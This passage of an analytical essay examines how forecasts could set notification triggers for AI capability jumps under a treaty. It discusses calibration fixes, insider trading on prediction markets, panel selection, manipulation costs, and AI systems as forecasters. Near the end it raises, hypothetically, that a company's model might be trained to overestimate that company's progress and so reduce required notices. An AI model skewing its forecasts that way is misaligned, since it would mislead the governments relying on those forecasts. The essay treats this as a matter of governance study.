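For example, results on the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey that use percentages differed from the median forecasts by +20 points (Cybench), +12.6 (OSWorld), +0.7 (FrontierMath) and −7.1 (SWE-bench Verified). The typical size of these misses, measured as the square root of the average squared miss, is 12.3 points. A trigger at 1.645 times that size would be about 20 points above next year's median forecast.

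Adding the two misses from 2022, 37.6 points on MATH and 10.4 on MMLU, raises the typical size of a miss to 18.8 points and moves the trigger to 31 points above the median. Almost all of this increase comes from MATH. A single extraordinary result can therefore make the rule much less sensitive for years, starting just when governments have learned that such results are possible.

One refinement is to divide each miss by how uncertain that question was. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) does something similar when predicting how much share prices will fluctuate. It divides each day's miss by the fluctuation its model predicted for that day. For AI, forecasters could divide by the stated spread, so that a 10-point miss would count for more on a saturated benchmark than on a new one.

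Correcting the width does not remove the bias. If the forecasts had half the correct width and a bias b equal to σ, correcting the width so that s equals σ lowers the alarm rate from 57% to 26%. To get back to 5%, the parties must also add the average past miss to the forecast. The four misses from 2025 average +6.6 points, but the standard error of that average is about 6 points, so the true bias could easily be near zero or twice as large.

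### Recalibrating the percentiles

Another fix keeps the crowd's distribution but changes which percentile sets off the alarm. The parties list the percentile at which each past result fell, then choose a level that only 5% of those results exceeded. In the Metaculus tournament, 5% of 32 results is between one and two, so the trigger would move from the crowd's 95th percentile to about the 96th or 97th. For an intended alarm rate of 10%, it would move further, from the 90th percentile to about the 95th.

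Recalibration needs a minimum number of past results. Suppose past and future results are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Then the next result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it has the highest percentile yet is 1 in n + 1, where n is the number of past results. With 19 past results, a rule that sounds the alarm only on a new record does so 5% of the time. With five, the lowest rate such a rule can have is 17%. If AI progress is speeding up, past and future results are not exchangeable, so these rates are no longer guaranteed.

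Forecasts of yes-or-no events need a different calculation. In his analysis of an earlier Metaculus series, Prieto fitted a single factor by which to multiply the logarithm of each forecast's odds. The reciprocal of this factor measures overconfidence, and a reciprocal below 1 means the forecasts were too cautious. He estimated it at 0.483 from 23 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.145 to 1.001.

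At his central estimate, a stated probability of 20% should be about 5%, and 10% should be about 1%. At the upper end of the interval, neither forecast needs correcting. At the lower end, the 10% becomes less than one in a million. If a treaty required notice of events with a probability below 10%, an event the crowd had put at 20% might or might not qualify, depending on the size of the correction, which 23 questions are too few to estimate precisely.

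### Adjusting the trigger after every result

Adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced, does not require anyone to estimate the bias. They designed it for data whose behaviour changes over time in unknown ways. Applied to a notification rule, it adjusts one number after every result, the share of the forecast distribution that lies above the trigger:

next share = current share + γ × (target − alarm)

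The target is the alarm rate the parties want. The alarm is 1 if the trigger fired and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much each result moves the trigger.

With a target of 5%, a current share of 5% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a result that sets off the alarm lowers the next share to 0.05 + 0.005 × (0.05 − 1), or 0.04525. This moves the trigger from the 95th percentile to about the 95.5th, which is from 76.4 to 76.9 for a forecast with a median of 60 and a spread of 10. Each result that does not set off the alarm raises the share by 0.00025, so it takes 19 of them to undo one alarm, which matches the one-in-twenty rate the parties asked for.

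Such small steps would hardly help a treaty that resolves a few questions a year. If γ were ten times larger, at 0.05, a single alarm would move the trigger to the 99.75th percentile, or a score of 88 in the same example. A second alarm would push the share below zero, and no score could set off the trigger on any of the next 19 questions. Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability.

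The method works well where data are plentiful. For share prices, Gibbs and Candès used the previous 1,250 trading days to set the width of each day's prediction range, aiming for the ranges to contain 90% of results. The adaptive version stayed close to that target throughout, while a fixed version failed badly on shares in the US mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They examined 12 stocks and chose four to show because the fixed version clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version performed well on all 12.

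For AI forecasts, the mathematical guarantee is too loose to be much use. If the starting share is 5%, the alarm rate over T questions can differ from the target by at most (0.95 + γ)/(Tγ). With the small step and 40 questions, this limit is about 480 percentage points, so it rules out no alarm rate. Guaranteeing an alarm rate within 5 points of the target would take 3,820 questions with the small step and 400 with the large one. The method would usually do better than these worst cases, but no AI forecasting project has resolved close to 400 benchmark questions.

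Even with enough questions, the guarantee covers only the average alarm rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee for this reason. A rule could raise an alarm on every question during one year of rapid progress, raise none for the next 19 years, and still meet its 5% target.

### Using newer forecasts

The simplest fix is to replace an old forecast with a recent one. In 2021, the Hypermind crowd expected the best MATH score in June 2023 to be 21%. By July 2022, after the Minerva result, its median forecast was 64.1%, and *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* reports a Metaculus median of 74%. The actual score was 69.6%. The gain was 4.4 times as large as the 2021 forecast implied, 1.4 times as large as the newer Hypermind forecast implied, and 0.8 times as large as the Metaculus forecast implied. A trigger set at 1.5 times the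 expected gain would have fired only with the 2021 forecast.

Newer forecasts can also overshoot. Epoch AI reports that the median FrontierMath forecast made before OpenAI's o3 raised the record was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. One of Epoch AI's analysts predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, but it ended the year at 40.7%. He later thought he had put too much weight on o3.

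Updating the forecast can hide the surprise that the treaty is meant to report. If the crowd updates its FrontierMath forecast the day after o3 appears, the new median already includes the jump, and any later comparison will look normal. The parties can avoid this by comparing each new record with the forecast in force the day before the news, and only then asking for a new forecast. But a trigger that works this way detects only sudden jumps. A capability could grow far faster than anyone had expected three years earlier without ever being far above the previous quarter's forecast.

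### What the corrections cost

Most of these repairs need many resolved questions of the right kind, and few exist. Only four of the 38 resolved questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* concerned the AI achievements discussed above. Pooling AI questions with others gives more data but mixes errors in opposite directions, as Prieto found for benchmarks and hardware.

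Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a correction based on their past misses corrects for the same error twice. On MMLU, the Hypermind crowd's forecast for June 2022 had been 10.4 points too low. If an official had added 10.4 points to the forecasts for June 2023, Hypermind's would have risen from 72.5% to 82.9%, much closer to the actual result of 86.4%. But Metaculus's would have risen from about 83% to about 93%, turning a miss of 3 points into one of 7. On MATH, adding the 2022 miss of 37.6 points would have lifted both crowds' forecasts above 100%.

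It is hard to tell from outside whether forecasters have already adjusted, and the evidence since 2025 is mixed. AI Digest's respondents were nearly right about benchmarks that year. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the following 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who works at METR writes that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later. An official who had decided from the 2025 benchmark results that no correction was needed would have been proved wrong within weeks.

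Todd suggests roughly correcting company leaders' predictions by assuming that what they predict for six months ahead will take six to 18 months. That might help people interpret the leaders' statements, but a correction factor anywhere from one to three is far too loose for a rule that determines whether a notice is due.

Correcting the forecast too much is also a problem, because the trigger then misses real jumps. Suppose one gain in ten is a real jump, 2σ higher than an ordinary gain would be, and the forecast has the correct width. The table shows how a trigger at the 95th percentile performs.

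| Forecast for ordinary gains | Ordinary gains that set off an alarm | Real jumps that set off an alarm | Alarms that mark a real jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low by σ | 26% | 91% | 28% |
| Correct | 5% | 64% | 59% |
| Too high by σ | 0.4% | 26% | 88% |

A forecast that is too low triggers many unnecessary notices but misses few real jumps. If an official corrects it twice, making it too high by σ, the notices become very reliable but three in four real jumps go unreported. A government that considers a missed jump much worse than an unnecessary notice might therefore prefer not to correct a moderate underprediction.

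The most serious problem arises when progress is speeding up, because the corrected forecast rises with every surprise. For example, an index of AI ability might gain 10 points in the first year, then 15, 20, 25 and 30. Forecasters expect each year's gain to equal the last one, so they are always 5 points too low. An official notices the pattern after the first few years and adds 5 points to every later forecast. From then on the forecasts are exactly right and no alarm sounds, although the yearly gain triples by the fifth year. A forecast frozen at 10 points a year would have predicted a total gain of 50 points over the five years, half the actual gain of 100.

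Something similar may happen with the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Lifland and colleagues' earlier model had given it a probability below 4%, so a trigger at that model's 95th percentile would have fired. They have since built the faster pace into their forecasts. If AI development continues at that pace through 2027, a trigger based on the updated forecasts will not fire.

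The parties could keep the original forecast as well as the corrected one and check results against both. A result above the corrected forecast's 95th percentile would signal a sudden jump, while a result above only the original's would signal that progress had drifted far from what people expected when they signed the treaty. The second kind of notice would become routine if the acceleration lasted, so the parties would have to agree in advance how often to send it.

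## Whether outside forecasters are neutral

Keeping two forecasts on file protects the parties to a treaty against honest mistakes, but not against forecasters who want a particular answer or already know it. The case for using outsiders is that they are neutral, which can mean two things. It can mean that they have no stake, so they gain nothing whether AI turns out stronger or weaker than expected, or that they are unbiased, so their forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average.

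Neutrality and accuracy don't always go together. The superforecasters of 2022 had no evident stake in AI but greatly underestimated its progress. Company leaders have an enormous stake, because the promise of fast progress attracts investment, yet in Todd's comparison they were only slightly too optimistic.

The parties can measure a forecaster's consistent bias once enough questions have resolved. An interest in the outcome is harder to detect, because it may begin only when the treaty does. If a crowd built its record when nothing depended on its forecasts, that record is weak evidence of how it would behave once those forecasts determined whether a party had to warn a rival.

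### Forecasters who already know

In an unusually clear case of inside knowledge, one participant withdrew from the MMLU questions in 2022 because he had seen GPT-4's score, which became public at least four months later. Some of the other participants' error therefore came from not knowing what OpenAI already had, rather than from misjudging how fast AI was improving.

When he mentioned his withdrawal in the discussion of Steinhardt's 2023 results, another reader objected that prediction markets, unlike stock markets, should encourage insider trading because their aim is accurate prediction. A third person strongly disagreed, arguing that employees and outside testers have promised to keep secrets and that a forecast can break that promise just as a conversation can. On this view, the forecast wrongs the company that shared the information, not the other traders.

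The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, takes much the same view. Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* explains that the agency's February 2026 advisory treats insider trading as a breach of a duty of trust to the source of the information. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* notes that the rule the advisory cites does not expressly prohibit insider trading, and that futures prices have always depended on traders with material information.

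Insiders make a forecast more accurate, but this is a drawback for a notification rule. Suppose outsiders expect a score of 60, with a 95th percentile of 76, and a laboratory has privately reached 80. If the laboratory's staff join the forecast and raise the whole distribution by 15 points, the forecast becomes much more accurate, but the 95th percentile rises to 91 and the release of the 80 no longer triggers a notification. The duty to notify exists to inform people without inside access, so the baseline should record what those people expected.

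That is a reason to exclude insiders, or at least to make panelists declare which unreleased models they have used. But exclusion can leak information too. If every panelist who works with one company withdraws from a question about hacking in the same week, the rest of the panel will infer that the company has an unreleased model with significant hacking ability.

### Bets on model releases

Recent cases suggest that some insiders still take part in forecasting. In December 2025, The Information reported that a few accounts on Polymarket, a site where people trade on the outcomes of events, had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000.

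Early in 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Such bets are suspicious but don't prove insider trading, since some new accounts will bet heavily and be right by luck.

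The largest case involving an AI developer came in May 2026, when the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleged that a Google engineer had made about $1.2 million on Polymarket from confidential company data. The bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches, not on AI, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*. Card Player repeats an unproven social media claim that the same account had earlier won more than $150,000 on the release of Google's Gemini 3.0 model.

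The suspected AI trades were mostly about release dates, but prediction markets also cover model scores. Struct, which tracks these markets, lists one with 142 traders and about $28,000 in volume on whether xAI's next model would reach a given score on Arena, a public leaderboard. A developer's staff might easily have a good idea of such a score before anyone else.

OpenAI now explicitly bans its employees from betting on confidential information, but few of the more than 100 companies, law firms and banks that the news site Semafor contacted had explicit rules about this, according to *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). The CFTC has signalled new regulations, but they may take a year or longer. According to JD Supra's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, contracts that depend on the actions of one person or a small group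 will probably get closer attention. A contract on a benchmark record that only a few companies can set comes close to fitting that description.

All these rules apply only to trades. An employee who used a secret score to answer an unpaid survey would probably be breaking only a contract with their employer. A treaty that relied on a panel would need its own rule against this.

### Who picks the panel

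Experts, superforecasters and the public give different forecasts, so whoever chooses among them partly decides what counts as surprising. In early 2026 the LEAP panel forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting accuracy run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. If AI beat that score in 2029, that would be earlier than the experts expected and later than the superforecasters expected.

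In 2022 the superforecasters expected less AI progress than the experts did, but here they expected it sooner, so negotiators cannot rely on one group to always give the cautious forecast. They could still pick whichever group suited them on each question. A country whose companies lead the field would want the group with the highest forecasts, so that it would send as few notices as possible, while a country waiting for notices would want the group with the lowest. Appointing one panel for several years, before anyone has written the questions, would remove most of that freedom.

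Nationality is a harder problem, because a rule between the United States and China needs forecasters whom both accept. No two governments have jointly recruited any of the crowds with a known track record. LEAP's public sample represents only Americans, and an American funder paid for both the Hypermind contest and the Metaculus tournament. China could object to any of these crowds without alleging cheating. A different national mix might also change the forecasts, since the AI researchers in the 2023 survey who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than the rest.

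The two governments could choose forecasters as in international arbitration, where each side often names some members of a panel and the two agree on the others. Alternatively, they could use only the recipient's panel, on the grounds that the notice is for the recipient's benefit. The United States would then warn China when an American result surprised Chinese forecasters. But a government that wanted more notices could recruit people who forecast low, and it would then be notified of every routine gain. Paying forecasters for accuracy would prevent this only if the government did not pay them more to forecast low.

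### Pushing the forecast up

A company or state that expects a strong result but would rather not announce it gains if the forecast rises beforehand. Economists long thought that attempts to push up a forecast this way would fail in a prediction market, because anyone who moves a price away from the truth lets other traders profit by moving it back, and may even attract better-informed traders.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how easily traders can manipulate prices, using 817 markets on the site Manifold. In each market, they randomly chose to bet the price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of the change, quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more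 traders, more activity or a duplicate on another platform were harder to move.

Manifold had only about 10,000 active users, most of whom were not betting for cash. But a follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that the effects of their bets lasted partly because the bets were small. A price 5 points too high still looks plausible, and traders who see it may change their own minds instead of correcting it. The older experiments that found quick recovery were different. In one, the experimenter bet on racehorses and cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes.

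Five points can be enough to avoid a notice. Suppose a treaty requires one for any gain that a market gave less than a 10% chance, and the market stands at 8%. On Manifold an automated dealer holds a stock of "yes" shares and a stock of "no" shares, each of which pays $1 if its side wins. The price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total. A buyer who pays x dollars causes the dealer to create x new shares of each kind, and then receives "yes" shares until the product of the two stocks is back to its old value. To move the price from p to r therefore costs

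√(yes × no) × (√(r/(1 − r)) − √(p/(1 − p)))

If a prediction market holds 9,200 "yes" and 800 "no" shares, the price of "yes" is 8%, and moving it to 13% costs about $249. The buyer gets about 2,430 "yes" shares. If the true chance is 8%, those shares are worth about $194, so the buyer loses about $55 on average. In a market a thousand times deeper, the purchase would cost about $249,000 and the average loss would be about $55,000, which a large company could still afford.

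A company that already knows its model will succeed does even better, because its shares will pay about $2,430. It would be pushing the price towards the truth, and nobody knows more than it does. The usual defence against manipulation, that manipulators are wrong and lose money to people who know more, would therefore not stop it, although it would be trading on inside information. A rival state that pushed the forecast down to receive more notices would face those losses.

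Large markets cost more to move. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, linked 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to news articles that quoted the odds. They estimated that it took $0.7–1.0 million of trading to move a price by five points and have the press cite it. The figure was similar for obscure and prominent markets because journalists seldom quoted the markets that were cheap to move. They warn that the estimate describes trading flows and is not evidence of manipulation. It overstates the obstacle to manipulating a market that a treaty relied on, because the treaty would make even an obscure benchmark market matter whether or not newspapers quoted it.

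Making a decision depend on a forecast can give a neutral person a stake in it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a paper on using markets for decisions, cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain markets whose prices determine a decision, a neutral and fully informed trader may profit by causing a worse decision. Notification would not always work like that, because the score usually settles the bet whatever the government does. But if a notice led a government to delay a model, the delay could change that score. Incentives outside the market have been studied less. The simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) leave out bettors who gain from an outcome outside the market, as any company or state subject to the rule would.

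A panel of named people is harder for strangers to infiltrate, but a few members can still skew its forecast, depending on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose they average the members' probabilities and get a bell curve with a median of 60% and a 95th percentile of 76%. If 4% of the members instead put all their probability on a score of 100%, the combined 95th percentile rises to 83%. If 5% do so, which is two people on a panel of 40, it rises to 100%, and no score can exceed it and set off the alarm.

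Taking the median of each member's 95th percentile is much safer than the other aggregation method, which lets two people disable the treaty. With the median, a dishonest quarter of the panel could raise the trigger only to the level that two thirds of the honest members' 95th percentiles fall below, and a bloc would need at least half the panel to control it.

### Who publishes the score

Manipulators can also influence the result itself. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds evidence that traders with short-term bets on an asset's price trade the asset just before the bets settle to make them pay off. An AI developer has more control over its model's benchmark score than those traders have over an asset's price, because it decides whether to run the test, how much computing power to allow, and when to publish.

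A company could evade a rule that compares each record with the latest forecast by publishing its results in stages. Suppose the best score is 40%, the crowd's 95th percentile is 76%, and a company has a system that scores 90%. If the company published the 90% immediately, the rule would require a notice. It could instead publish 75% from a weaker version in January, wait for the crowd to raise its 95th percentile to 92%, and publish the 90% in April. Neither result would require a notice, although the record would have more than doubled. Comparing the 90% with the older forecast would show that the result was unexpected, if that forecast covered April.

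An outside evaluator with access to unreleased systems would leave the company less room to influence the judgment. At present the company decides whether to grant that access, as Mother Jones points out in its account of METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access.

The evaluators' neutrality is also open to question. METR takes no money from AI companies and said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares. It disclosed that one of the report's coauthors had declined a job offer that Anthropic made during the project. Its updated policy would require someone in that position to step aside. METR also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. None of this shows that METR's findings are biased in either direction, and anyone who learns enough about these systems to judge them will probably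 know people who build them.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have no careers or friends to protect, and in 2026 their forecasts became good enough to make them a serious alternative to human forecasters. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter about forecasting, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Parity here means that the difference was no longer statistically detectable. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In the summer contest, while it was still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. The newsletter's writer works with Preseen, but he describes these contests as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

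Stricter comparisons had favoured people. Teams of professional forecasters outscored teams of the best AI systems in all four quarterly tournaments that Metaculus ran between them from 2024 to 2025. In May 2026 the professionals still led individual AI systems on its leaderboard. Metaculus's own AI entrant in the Spring 2026 Cup finished in the top 3% of 1,130 people, but 33rd of the 54 who answered most of the questions.

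Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, objected to ForecastBench several months before the July announcement. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems answer different questions, so the organisers have to adjust for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. The organisers also test many systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the human score by luck. If 20 systems each had a 2% chance of doing so in a given round, at least one would succeed in about a third of rounds. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in these objections, as Preseen has in the opposite conclusion, but the objections are sound. Matching the human score on such a mixture of questions is weak evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks.

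AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress, as human forecasters do. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best of both have underestimated it every year, and that in mid-2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. If mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis claimed in November, that forecast will look poor. The repeated underestimates may be a single run of bad luck, since all AI capabilities tend to rise together. Or forecasting from past rates of change, which works well in most subjects, may work badly for AI.

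Prompting doesn't seem to remove the lean. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI system asked to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress raises its answers to every AI question without working out what those views would imply.

AI forecasters also bring back the problem of forecasters having a stake in the outcome, because Preseen and its competitors mostly build on models from the large AI companies. In a survey of 39 people who had entered AI systems in an autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament, 34 had used one of the most advanced models available. An OpenAI model might therefore help set expectations for OpenAI's next model. No company is known to have trained a model to overestimate the company's own progress, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if one did, because forecasts a few points higher than the human crowd's would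 look like the correction that the crowd's critics have asked for.

Combining models from several companies, as many builders do, would dilute any one company's influence but would not remove the companies' shared interest in sending fewer notices. The parties could instead agree on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Both governments could then inspect it and run the same questions on the same copy. But such a model becomes outdated. On the Daily Oracle benchmark, which tests predictions about news events, models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. The parties would have to replace the model regularly and renegotiate whose model to use each time.

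The parties would also have to save each forecast on the day they made it, because they could not reliably recreate it later. Researchers measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when they told language models to pretend not to know how events had turned out, so a model that has seen a result is a poor guide to what anyone expected beforehand.
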